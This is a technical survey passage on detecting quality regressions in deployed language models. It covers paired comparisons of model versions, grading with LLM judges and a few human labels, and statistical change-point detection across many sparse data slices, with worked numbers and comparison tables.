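The alternative is to draw fresh prompts each day and send them to both versions. Each day's difference then has its own errors, which average out over time. With 50 prompts a day and a 10% flip rate, the standard error of the average difference is 4.5 points on the first day and 1 point after 20 days. Running both versions doubles the number of answers to generate and grade, and it works only while the old version is still available, which an outside user can't ensure.

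The comparison can also miss server faults. If both versions run on the same servers, a fault there can degrade both and cancel out of the difference. To catch compiler or routing faults, a provider needs a reference copy of the model on hardware and software that it does not change.

### Grading with few human labels

The answers also have to be graded. Human graders are slow and expensive, so providers often use another language model instead. Zhang and colleagues use prediction-powered monitoring, which corrects many automatic grades using a few trusted ones.

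Suppose an automatic grader marks 15% of 1,500 answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 18% wrong, while the grader marks 14% of the same 100 as wrong. The grader understates the error rate by 4 points, so the corrected rate is 15 + 4 = 19%. This estimate is right on average however poor the grader is, because the human grades remove its bias. A good grader makes the estimate less noisy, because the gap between its grades and the human ones varies less from sample to sample. The method also uses past data to set how much weight to give the automatic grades.

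In the experiment with harder questions, the monitor received one correct label and 15 automatic ones at each time step. The harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, while one that used only the correct labels did so at 530. With a stronger grader, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. These delays are long partly because the method, unlike a CUSUM, tracks the average since monitoring began, so good early results offset a later decline.

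Li applies the same idea to separate slices, using a cheap grader to score every answer and an expensive one to score a sample. In one simulation, quality fell slightly on a single topic, and the cheap grader couldn't detect the fall. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the expensive grader scored 30% of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately did detect it on the same budget, though not in every run.

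### Cheap signals from the model itself

A model's uncertainty takes almost no extra computation to record. At each token, entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates. It is low when one candidate dominates and high when many are plausible. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a small classifier to predict an answer's quality from the pattern of entropy across its tokens, then averaged the predictions over each slice.

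Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained their classifier on two science and mathematics benchmarks and tested it on eight others. For eight of nine models, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90, with average errors of 3 to 13 points. On real users' requests in 11 categories, the estimates closely followed an automatic grader's scores for only four of the nine models. They recommend retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes, which makes it harder to use for catching regressions, since these often begin with such a change. A shift in entropy might still be a useful signal to start proper grading.

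Sheng and Lu tested whether such signals can pick out the individual answers that an update breaks. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, it often helped to add measures of how differently the two versions rated the same text. No signal was best for every task and every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best single signal.

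The signals were also less predictive without data on which answers the old version had got right, which a provider usually lacks for live traffic. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the new version's confidence ranked a broken answer above an intact one 82% to 85% of the time when that data was available. Without it, confidence ranked broken answers above all the others only 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Internal signals may help a provider choose which answers to grade, but they can't yet replace grading.

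### When the grader changes

A stricter grader lowers scores just as a worse model does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models grade the same fixed set of research proposals. The new Qwen version gave higher grades than the old one, by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual scores. For a slice with 100 scores a day, the daily average varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the shift equals three standard deviations of that average. A shift of that size towards leniency could hide a real regression, and one towards strictness would look like a regression in every slice that shares the grader.

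The new Mistral version failed in another way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each. A grader like this produces no error message and would hide almost any regression. Yet the same version could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. A grader change can therefore affect only some slices and look like a sparse regression.

Changing the grading set-up can affect scores even more drastically. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that eight stored answers averaged 0 out of 10 under one version of the grader, 8 under the next and 10 under a third. It recommends fixing the grader's version and never pooling scores from different versions. Zhang and Yang propose that if the grader has to be replaced, the provider should first test the new one with about 200 gradings of items of known quality. If the new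 grader's scores differ from the old one's only by a shift, the provider can recalibrate them. If it ranks items differently, the provider has to regrade the old answers. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the provider shouldn't use it.

A provider that rents its grader through an API may not know when the grader changes. Li handles this with a fixed set of answers that people graded before monitoring began. The current grader rescores one of these answers at regular intervals. Since the answers and their human grades stay the same, only a change in the grader can shift the gap between its scores and the human ones. If this gap triggers an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon afterwards, Li attributes the main monitor's alarm to the grader, and otherwise to the model.

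The rule worked well in tests with real grader changes. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the rule did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second task, grading summaries. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after each new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

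A provider following Li's rule would also blame the grader when both alarms have real causes, and so could dismiss a true regression that coincided with a grader change. Each kind of task needs its own human-graded answers, because a grader can change on only one kind. With 50 answers for each of 400 slices, people would have to grade 20,000.

Running both versions on the same prompts avoids much of this work. If the same grader scores both sets of answers on the same day, a uniform shift in strictness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A new grader that gives higher scores to one version's writing style would still produce a false difference.

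## How small a change in a few slices can be detected?

The smallest loss a monitor can detect depends on how much data it has and how much the provider knows about where to look. Suppose again that an update lowers the scores of four of 400 slices by 5 points each. The provider knows the date of the update and sends 50 fresh prompts per slice to both versions every day, and 10% of them flip. After a fixed number of days, it runs a single test for losses. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the loss. The noise is independent across slices.

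### Days of data needed

The test raises an alarm if the observed loss exceeds 1.645 standard errors, because chance alone produces a larger one only 5% of the time. If the true loss were exactly 1.645 standard errors, the test would miss it half the time. To be caught 80% of the time, the true loss has to be 0.842 standard errors larger, or 2.487 in total. After N prompts the standard error is √(flip rate / N), so the number of prompts needed is

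N = 2.487² × flip rate / loss².

This is the power formula of Kübler and colleagues, solved for N. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general version for comparing two models. This version tests for differences in either direction, so it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. In the paper's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

For one damaged slice that the provider picked in advance, the formula gives about 247 prompts, or five days of data.

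The overall average falls by only 0.05 points, a hundredth of the loss in a damaged slice. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, so detecting this drop takes 10,000 times as many prompts as detecting the loss in a damaged slice, or about 2.5 million. The 400 slices together supply 20,000 prompts a day, so the provider waits about 124 days.

Testing every slice separately avoids this dilution but requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the tests, which leaves 0.0125% for each. The alarm threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.66 standard errors, and the true loss has to be 4.50 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection. A given damaged slice then needs about 810 prompts, or 16 days. The provider will probably get its first correct alarm sooner, because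 any of the four damaged slices can trigger it. The chance that at least one does reaches 80% after about eight days.

If the provider knows which four slices to watch, it can pool their prompts and run one test at the original threshold. The test needs 247 prompts in total, which take about 1.2 days to collect at 200 a day.

| What the provider tests | Days to detect a 5-point loss | Smallest loss detectable after 60 days |
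|---|---|---|
| The average of all 400 slices | 124 | 7.2 points |
| Each slice, to flag a given damaged one | 16 | 2.6 points |
| Each slice, to flag at least one of the four | 8 | 1.9 points |
| The four damaged slices, pooled | 1.2 | 0.7 points |

Halving the loss quadruples the wait in every row, and doubling the flip rate doubles the wait. Kübler and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations. Pooling all tasks into one test worked best when every task got worse, and testing the largest drop worked best when only one task did.

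A provider that knows which four slices changed can detect the change a week or two sooner. A better test than Bonferroni might recover some of that time for a provider that doesn't know them, but there is a limit to how much any test can recover.

### The limit for any test

Statisticians call such a limit a minimax detection boundary. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains that it has two parts. An upper bound means that some test meets a target error rate whenever the change is stronger than a certain level. A matching lower bound means that every test misses that target in the worst case when the change is below that level.

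In *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019) found this boundary for independent streams. In their model, each slice's daily score is its true level plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. At some unknown time, the true levels of at most s slices change and then stay at their new values. The test only has to detect whether any change took place, not when or in which slices.

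The strength of a change combines its size with the amount of data on either side of it:

ρ² = [t₀(n − t₀) / n] × (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_p²).

Here p is the number of slices, n is the number of days, t₀ is the last day before the change, and δ_j is the shift in slice j in standard deviations, which is zero if the slice didn't change. The factor in square brackets is an effective number of days. It is largest when the change falls in the middle of the record, because the test compares the average before the change with the average after it, and an average over only a few days is noisy.

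Suppose a provider compares its live model with a reference copy on unchanged hardware, and a server fault begins on an unknown day. If four slices each lose 5 points and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 4.47 points, each shift is 1.12 standard deviations and the squared shifts add up to 5. In a 60-day record with the fault starting after day 30, the effective number of days is 30 × 30 / 60 = 15, so ρ² is 5 × 15 = 75. If the fault starts after day 50, the effective number of days falls to 50 × 10 / 60 ≈ 8.3, and ρ² falls to about 42.

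Liu and colleagues proved that the minimum detectable strength has two forms. Write L for log log(8n), where log is the natural logarithm. Then, up to a constant factor,

- if s is at least √(pL), the minimum ρ² is √(pL);
- if s is below √(pL), the minimum ρ² is s × log(e × pL / s²), or L if that is larger.

Here e is about 2.718. The first case is the dense regime and the second is the sparse regime. The boundary between them is close to the earlier rule of thumb of √p slices, with a small correction because the date of the change is unknown.

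For a 60-day record, L is 1.82. The dividing line between the sparse and dense regimes is at 27 affected slices when there are 400 in total, and at 135 when there are 10,000. Four affected slices are in the sparse regime in both cases. A provider could reach 10,000 slices by splitting each of the 400 among 25 user groups. The dense formula gives the strength a change needs to be detected by a test that doesn't use the sparsity.

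| Slices | Sparse formula, four affected | Dense formula |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 135 |

Looking for a sparse change helps modestly with 400 slices and a lot with 10,000. The dense figure grows with the square root of the number of slices, so it is five times as large with 10,000 slices as with 400. The sparse figure grows much more slowly, because the number of slices appears only inside a logarithm in its formula.

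These figures are orders of magnitude, because the theorem guarantees only that some constant multiple of each is enough and some smaller multiple is too little, without specifying the multiples. Liu and colleagues narrowed them down for very long records with many slices. In the dense regime, the multiple tends to 2, with log log(n) in place of log log(8n). In the sparse regime, it lies between 1 and 2, but this result requires s to be much larger than log log(n). Here s is 4 and log log(n) is 1.4, which hardly meets that condition.

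### Keeping only the large shifts

To show that a test can reach the boundary, Liu and colleagues constructed one. It starts by comparing the first t days of the record with the last t. For each slice it computes

Y = (sum of the first t scores − sum of the last t scores) / √(2t).

If nothing has changed, Y is standard normal noise. If the change falls anywhere between the two periods, Y also contains the shift. The test doesn't use data from the days between them, so we don't need to know exactly when the change happened.

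To detect a dense change, the test squares the Y values, subtracts 1 from each and adds them up. The 1 is the expected square of pure noise, so the total should be close to zero if nothing changed. Squaring prevents gains in some slices from cancelling losses in others, as they do in the overall average. But each of the 400 slices adds noise, so the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2 × 400), or about 28.

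To detect a sparse change, the test adds up Y² − ν over only the slices where |Y| is at least a threshold a. The constant ν is the average value of Y² among pure-noise slices that pass the threshold, so the total averages zero when nothing has changed.

With a threshold of 3, ν is about 10.8, and on average only about one of 400 undamaged slices passes. If Y is 4.5 in each of the four damaged slices, then without a threshold each adds 4.5² − 1, or about 19, and together they add 77 to a total with noise of 28. The threshold halves their combined contribution to about 38, or 9.4 each, but it cuts the noise by a factor of about 15, to about 1.9.

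A higher threshold removes more noise but may also remove damaged slices. A damaged slice whose Y averages 4.5 still has a 7% chance of falling below a threshold of 3.

This trade-off also explains the form of the sparse formula. Roughly p × e^(−a²/2) undamaged slices pass a threshold of a, and that number varies by about its square root. For s damaged slices to stand out, this variation should be no larger than s, which happens once a² reaches about 2 × log(p/s²). Each damaged slice needs a squared shift of about that size, so the total strength needed is on the order of s × log(p/s²). When s reaches √p, the logarithm is zero and no threshold is needed.

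The theorem uses a higher threshold than this, partly to make the proof work. With 400 slices, 60 days and s = 4, the threshold is 4.4, which is even stricter than the Bonferroni test's 3.66. If none of the 400 slices had regressed, the chance of any of them reaching 4.4 in one comparison would be less than 1%. A provider would do better to choose its thresholds by simulating data without a change. *Efficient sparsity adaptive changepoint estimation* (Moen, Glad and Tveten, 2023) recommends this for the penalties in a related method.

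### When the number of damaged slices is unknown

The right threshold depends on s, the number of slices that changed, which a provider rarely knows. Liu and colleagues therefore run the test for several values of s and raise an alarm if any of the tests does. They can skip some values because a test designed for four slices also works reasonably well for three or five. With 400 slices and a 60-day record, they would use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, plus a test without a threshold for dense changes. Not knowing s raises the minimum detectable strength by at most a constant factor.

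A provider therefore doesn't have to choose between a sparse test and a dense one. Moen and colleagues use a similar list of values for s and subtract a penalty from each score so that no value produces frequent false alarms. Their software is also fast, with computing time that grows almost in proportion to the amount of data.

In the example with a known update date and 400 slices, a sum of squares over all slices detects the loss with 80% probability after about 15 days, compared with eight days for at least one correct alarm from separate tests. These waits correspond to strengths of about 76 and 42, two to three times the figures from the formulas. With 10,000 slices, the waits are about 71 and 13 days. The overall average would take more than eight years.

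The sum of squares does much better than the average here because only four slices changed. If all 400 slices lost the same amount, the average could detect a change with a strength of only about 6, well below the 27 in the dense formula. The theorem still holds because it covers the worst case, including changes that raise some slices and lower others. A provider that also wants to catch a small loss across all slices should keep monitoring the average.

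### The price of not knowing when or where

The unknown date of the change affects the formulas only through L, an iterated logarithm that grows very slowly. Lengthening the record from 60 days to ten years raises L from 1.82 to 2.33. With 400 slices, four of them affected, this raises the minimum strength from about 19 to 20.

Not knowing the date of a change raises the smallest detectable change only slightly, because tests for neighbouring dates are nearly the same. Testing for a change ten days ago uses most of the same data as testing for one nine days ago. Liu and colleagues therefore use only values of t that double each time. In a 60-day record these are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. Whatever the true date, one of these values covers more than half of the shorter of the two periods before and after the change.

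This shortcut wastes data. If the fault begins ten days before the end, comparing the last eight days with the first eight gives a strength of 20, while using the full record gives 42. The loss doesn't grow with the length of the record, so it doesn't affect the theorem, but it could delay an alarm considerably. Moen and colleagues instead compare all the days before a candidate date with all the days after it, which keeps the full strength when the candidate date is correct.

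Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, found the exact detection limit for a single stream. For the hardest dates, the strength has to be about 2 × log log(n). They attribute this requirement to the number of orders of magnitude that the date can take, which is about log(n). A change well away from both ends of the record needs only a constant strength, but monitors usually want to catch recent changes, which lie close to the end.

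Not knowing which slices changed raises the minimum detectable strength more than not knowing the date does. If the provider knows the date, it can compare one average before the change with one after it, and the iterated logarithm drops out of the formulas. If it knows the four slices, it can discard the other 396 and set p = 4. The minimum strengths for a 60-day record are as follows, up to constant factors.

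| | Date known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Four slices known | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Four slices unknown, among 400 | 17 | 19 |
| Four slices unknown, among 10,000 | 30 | 32 |

The Bonferroni calculation, which uses actual error rates, gives similar results. Testing one slice picked in advance takes 247 prompts after a known update. Searching 400 slices raises this to about 810. Searching five possible dates as well brings the total to 2,000 tests but raises the number of prompts only to about 960. These figures account for the search but not for estimating the level before the change, which a provider that doesn't know the date also has to do.

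A provider can detect smaller changes by learning which slices tend to fail. Knowing the exact date of an update helps much less, at least when the provider analyses the whole record once.

### What the limit assumes

The theorem assumes normally distributed noise. This is a poor approximation for a slice with five flips a day, but a much better one after 16 days, when the slice has about 80 flips. It also helps that accuracy scores can't take extreme values.

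Other scores, such as the length or cost of an answer, can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that very large values occur more often. In *Robust mean change point testing in high-dimensional data with heavy tails*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that such noise mainly hurts the detection of sparse changes, because an extreme chance value in one slice looks like a real change there. If the noise has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment (the average of its fourth power), the sparse regime can vanish, so a change in a few slices is as hard to detect as one in all of them. Tests can recover performance close to the normal case if the change is known to lie at least a short distance from both ends of the record.

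Assuming equal noise in every slice is another simplification. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model and saw that flip rates differ widely between tasks. A provider can divide each slice's score by that slice's standard deviation, but a 5-point loss then counts for more in a steady slice than in a noisy one. Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen (2022) worked out the detection limit for streams with different, known noise levels in *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models*. The limit depends on all the noise levels and on the number of affected streams.

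The noise also has to be independent from day to day. Liu and colleagues examined weak dependence over time for dense changes, using a number B to bound the total dependence between one day's noise and that of all other days. The minimum strength is multiplied by 1 + B and gains an extra term of B × p. With 400 slices and B = 0.1, the extra term is 40, which is larger than the original 27. This term arises because the provider no longer knows exactly how large the sum of squares should be when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues also show that dependence between slices can make detection harder or easier.

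The theorem also doesn't cover a record with several changes, although a provider may update its model several times in 60 days. A later change can partly reverse an earlier one, so comparing the two ends of the record may miss both. Moen and colleagues search shorter intervals and allow any number of changes. Their formula has log(n) where Liu and colleagues have log log(8n), which raises the figure for four slices among 400 from 19 to about 23. In their method, a change's strength depends on the number of days to the nearest other change or end of the record, so frequent updates leave less data for detecting each one.

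*High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* uses a different method, which starts with very short segments of the record and repeatedly merges neighbouring segments that look alike. It measures the difference between two segments by the sum of squares over all streams and by the largest shift in any one stream. A large value of either delays the merger, so the method can find both dense and sparse changes in the same record.

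Finally, the calculations assume that the provider has all the data and tests once. A provider that repeated the 5% test every morning would have far more than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at some point. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) gives detection limits for data that arrive day by day, expressed as a minimum detection delay.

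## Which procedures raise an alarm as the data arrive?

A monitor that runs daily needs a statistic it can update with each day's scores. Statisticians compare monitoring procedures by setting them to the same average run length, often 5,000 observations, and measuring the detection delay. If one observation is a day's scores, 5,000 observations take almost 14 years, so this standard is stricter than most providers would need.

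The best possible delay depends on how fast evidence builds up. If a slice falls by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that fall grows by δ²/2 a day on average. Xie and colleagues quote a lower bound on the average delay, which for long run lengths is about the logarithm of the run length divided by this daily growth. In the example with 100 prompts per slice a day, δ is 1.25, so each damaged slice adds 0.78 a day. With a run length of 5,000, the bound is about 11 days for one damaged slice and 2.7 days for four, if the damaged slices are known in advance. If they aren't, the monitor has to pick up the evidence from the four slices without also adding the noise of the other 396.

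### Adding up the CUSUMs or taking the largest

The statistician Yajun Mei proposed in 2010 that a monitor should add up the CUSUMs of all the streams. Each one has the form

R_t = max(0, R_(t−1) + δ(x_t − δ/2)),

which is the earlier CUSUM with k = δ/2, multiplied by δ. The monitor raises an alarm when the total over all slices exceeds a threshold. Each CUSUM finds its own starting day, so the slices don't have to change together. This suits an update that a provider rolls out to one region after another.

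The drawback of summing the CUSUMs is the noise from undamaged slices. Huang (2023), in *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood*, compares several procedures on 100 streams with δ = 1. An undamaged stream's CUSUM averages about 0.54, so the total is about 54 when nothing has changed. For a run length of 5,000, the threshold must be 88.5. A single damaged stream adds only half a unit per observation, and the average delay in detecting it was 53 observations.

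A monitor can instead use only the largest CUSUM. This is equivalent to running a separate chart for each slice with the same high threshold, and it works well when only one slice has changed.

### Assuming that few slices have changed

Yao Xie and David Siegmund proposed a compromise in 2013. Their score assumes that each stream changes with a small probability p₀. The monitor looks back over the last r days, for every r up to 200, and computes for each slice

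Z = (sum of the last r daily shortfalls) / √r.

In an undamaged slice Z is standard normal noise. In a slice that changed r days ago it averages δ√r. The score for that value of r is the sum over all slices of

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^(Z²/2)),

with any negative Z counted as zero. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest of the 200 scores exceeds a threshold. The term e^(Z²/2) is the likelihood ratio for the shift that best fits the data, so the provider doesn't have to guess δ, as it does for Mei's total.

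In 2017, Hock Peng Chan refined the formula by replacing e^(Z²/2) with 0.83 × e^(Z²/4). In an undamaged slice, the original term has an infinite average because very large values of Z, though rare, contribute so much to the average. The new term averages exactly 1, so the product of these terms over all slices is a likelihood ratio, and the chance that noise pushes the score above b for a given day and a given r is at most e^(−b).

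The table shows how much a single slice contributes when p₀ is 0.05, or 1/√400. The second column gives the contribution without the mixture, when p₀ is 1.

| Z in the slice | No mixture | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 4.5 | 10.13 | 7.13 | 2.01 |

Without the mixture, a slice with Z = 1 contributes 5% as much as one with Z = 4.5. Xie and Siegmund's formula reduces this to less than 0.5%, so hundreds of undamaged slices add little noise. Contributions to Chan's score are smaller throughout, but its alarm threshold is also lower. For 100 streams and a run length of 5,000, Gong and colleagues set the threshold at 4.25 for Chan's score and 19.5 for Xie and Siegmund's.

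Chan applied a similar transformation to the CUSUMs in Mei's total. In Huang's comparison, the change cut the delay for a single damaged stream from 53 observations to 26.

The threshold with a theoretical guarantee for Chan's score in this setting is 18.42, more than four times the one Gong and colleagues use, so researchers usually set thresholds by simulation. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, describe a shortcut based on the time to a false alarm, which roughly follows an exponential distribution, so about 37% of waits are longer than the average. To get an average run length of 5,000, one can simulate many records of 5,000 observations with no change and choose the threshold that the score never reaches in 37% of them.

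### Using one slice to date the change in the others

A fixed window of 200 days limits what a monitor can find. If a loss is so faint that 200 days of data don't reveal it, waiting longer doesn't help. Chen and colleagues avoid the window in their procedure, called ocd (for online changepoint detection). Each day it does the following:

1. It updates a CUSUM for each slice and each of several assumed shift sizes, in both directions. With 400 slices there are ten sizes, each smaller than the last by a factor of √2.
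2. For each CUSUM, it notes how many days, t, have passed since the CUSUM was last at zero. This is that slice's estimate of how long ago the change happened.
3. It adds up the scores of every other slice over the same t days and divides each sum by √t, which gives a Z value for each slice.
4. It squares these Z values and adds them up twice, once over all slices and once over only those where Z is beyond a cut-off of √(2 log p) in either direction. For 400 slices the cut-off is about 3.5.

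The procedure raises an alarm if the largest CUSUM, the largest full sum or the largest sum with the cut-off exceeds its own threshold. In simulations with 100 streams and a moderate change, the CUSUM was usually the first to exceed its threshold when one stream had changed. The sum with the cut-off was usually first when ten streams had changed, and the full sum was usually first when all of them had.

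The provider has to specify the smallest total change worth detecting, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A poor guess has little effect on the delay. With ten changed streams and a total change of 1, the average delay was 50 observations when the specified value was right, 47 when it was four times too large and 55 when it was four times too small.

Chen and colleagues also ran ocd on records from 39 ground-motion sensors in California. They first had to remove trends and much of the dependence between successive readings. ocd raised an alarm 9.8 seconds after a small earthquake 50 km away, a distance the first waves take about eight seconds to travel.

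The procedure assumes that the level before the change is known, so a short stored baseline causes the same problem for it as for a single CUSUM.

### Counting small p-values

Higher criticism combines p-values. In the version by Gong and colleagues, the monitor runs a CUSUM in every slice and works out how often an undamaged slice would have a CUSUM at least that high. It then checks whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. If n of N slices have p-values of π or less, the excess in standard deviations is

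(n − Nπ) / √(Nπ(1 − π)).

The higher-criticism statistic is the largest excess over all cut-offs π, usually considering only the smallest fifth of the p-values.

Suppose four of 400 slices have p-values of 0.001 or less. Chance would produce 0.4 such slices on average, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the excess is 5.7 standard deviations. A Bonferroni test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if at least one slice has a p-value below 0.000125, so it could miss all four.

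The cut-off with the largest excess also gives a list of suspect slices, those with p-values at or below it. An engineer can use the list to decide where to look first, although it can include undamaged slices by chance. P-values also put different kinds of scores on one scale, so a provider can combine accuracy with answer length or refusal rates.

Gong and colleagues print a formula that divides by a standard deviation based on n/N instead of π. With 100 streams, its value can never exceed 5, but they set the threshold at 9.93 in their simulations, so they presumably used the version above.

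Huang's sparsity-likelihood method also starts from p-values. For each look-back period it gives every slice the score

log(1 + λ₁ × (log N / N) × f₁(p) + λ₂ × f₂(p) / √(N log N)),

where f₁(p) = 1/(p(2 − log p)²) − 1/2 and f₂(p) = 1/√p − 2. Both functions average zero in an undamaged slice, and the provider chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The f₂ term responds to moderately small p-values in many slices, and the f₁ term to extremely small ones in a few. With 400 slices and both weights set to 1, a p-value of 0.001 adds 0.60 through f₂ and 0.18 through f₁. A p-value of one in a million adds 20 through f₂ and 60 through f₁.

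The method can use exact binomial p-values, so it doesn't need the normal approximation, which fails for slices with few prompts. Huang tested this on 100 streams with five trials each per step. In the affected streams, the probability of an event, such as a wrong answer, rose from 0.1% to 5%. With a run length of 5,000, the average delay was 7.6 steps when five streams changed and 1.9 when 30 did. A real regression would usually raise the error rate by a much smaller factor.

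### Reusing a test designed for complete records

The minimax test by Liu and colleagues analyses a complete record. A provider could rerun it every day, but would need to store all past data because the dates the test compares move forward each day. The CHAD detector, introduced by Moen (2025) in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, avoids this need by using a changing grid of candidate dates.

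On day 60, CHAD tests ten candidate dates for the last day before the change: 17, 33, 41, 45, 49, 53, 55, 57, 58 and 59. On day 61, it adds day 60 and drops day 45. For each candidate date, it needs only the running total of each slice's scores up to that day, so it can discard the individual scores. It compares each slice's average score up to that date with its average afterwards, then applies cut-offs suited to different numbers of damaged slices, as in the original test.

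The grid is dense for recent dates and sparse for old ones. If the change falls in the second half of the record, some candidate date is at least half as far back as the true change, and no further back. Comparing at that date instead of the true one reduces the apparent shift by at most a third. In Moen's single-stream simulations, searching the grid detected changes only moderately later than searching every date, and the difference was clearest for weak changes.

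CHAD estimates the earlier level from the record, so it doesn't need a separate baseline. It also limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter guarantee than one on the average run length. Its thresholds therefore rise slowly over time.

### Which procedures are fastest

The table gives average delays for 100 independent streams with a run length of 5,000, when some streams shift by one standard deviation. The first five rows are from Huang, who took the results for the older methods from Chan's paper. The last three are from Gong and colleagues. The two papers' definitions of delay may differ by about one observation.

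| Procedure | 1 stream changes | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei's total | 53.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Mei's total with Chan's transformation | 26.4 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Xie and Siegmund | 31.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan | 26.8 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Sparsity likelihood (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1) | 25.9 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| ocd | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
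| Smallest p-value | 18.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Higher criticism | 16.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Gong and colleagues define the shift by a formula that would make it about three standard deviations here. But their delays for Chan's procedure match those in Chan's paper for a shift of one standard deviation, so they almost certainly used that shift.

Higher criticism appears to detect changes fastest when one to five streams change, but the delays in the last two rows look too short. If all streams have the same noise, picking the smallest p-value is the same as running 100 separate charts. For the 100 charts together to average one false alarm per 5,000 observations, each needs an average run length of 500,000. By Siegmund's approximation, even a chart tuned to exactly this shift would then take 22 or 23 observations to detect it, not 18. The true run lengths in those two rows may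 therefore have been shorter than 5,000, so higher criticism's lead is uncertain.

The other rows show a clearer pattern. Chan's procedure and sparsity likelihood are among the fastest when one stream changes and are never much slower than the fastest when more do. Mei's original total is the slowest of the first six for both sparse and dense changes. The choice of procedure matters most when very few or very many streams change. With five or ten changed streams, most of the delays are within a few observations of each other.

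Adding up the evidence from every stream works much less well when there are more streams. Gong and colleagues also tested a rule that sums the logarithms of all p-values. When ten of 10,000 streams changed, this rule almost never raised an alarm within 1,000 observations. Higher criticism took about 12 observations to raise one, Chan's procedure 13 and ocd 14.

Chen and colleagues tested weaker changes, with shifts that varied randomly in size and direction. They kept the total size of the shifts fixed as the number of changed streams rose. The run length was again 5,000.

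| Streams | Changed | Total size | ocd | Mei | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 47 | 126 | 47 | 42 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 584 | 970 | 2,147 | 1,889 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 74 | 268 | 90 | 102 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 67 | 317 | 80 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 361 | 2,127 | 1,020 | 2,075 |

Chan's procedure is slightly faster than ocd for the stronger sparse changes. For dense or very weak changes, ocd is faster, often much faster, because the two window-based procedures can't combine more than 200 observations. A wider window would help them but require more computing. Mei's total did badly partly because Chen and colleagues had to adapt it to shifts of unknown size by assuming the same small shift in every stream.

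Moen compared CHAD with ocd, the Mei, Xie–Siegmund and Chan procedures, and MdFOCuS, a recent method that approximates a search over all dates. The simulations used 100 streams, and 1, 5, 10 or 100 of them changed after observation 667. Moen set every threshold to give a 5% chance of a false alarm within 2,000 observations. Detection delays were very similar, except that Mei's procedure took much longer to detect strong changes and ocd was slightly slower when a single stream changed. In further simulations, the Chan and Xie–Siegmund procedures did slightly better with 1,000 streams and short records. When the level before the change was unknown, CHAD, MdFOCuS and the Xie–Siegmund procedure did best.

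In the running example, four of 400 slices each fall by 1.25 standard deviations, for a total size of 2.5. The largest size Chen and colleagues tested was 2. At that size, excluding Mei's total, the procedures detected a change in five streams after 12 to 14 observations among 100 streams and 16 to 21 among 2,000. Delays are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the total size, so a provider could expect an alarm after about 8 to 13 days. A separate chart takes about as long to flag a given damaged slice if the provider accepts a false alarm every 100 days, whereas these procedures would raise one only every 5,000 days.

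All these simulations used independent, normally distributed noise. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (Tveten and Glad, 2019) extends Xie and Siegmund's approach to correlated streams by monitoring selected weighted combinations of the streams.

### Memory and computing time

The procedures differ widely in how much they have to store. The figures below are for 400 slices, counting one stored number per slice for each CUSUM, daily score or running total.

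| Procedure | Numbers stored | How the work per day grows with the number of slices |
|---|---|---|
| Mei's total | 400 | In proportion |
| Higher criticism with CUSUMs | 400, plus a table of p-values | Slightly faster than in proportion, because of sorting |
| Xie and Siegmund, or Chan | 80,000 for a 200-day window | In proportion, for each of 200 look-backs |
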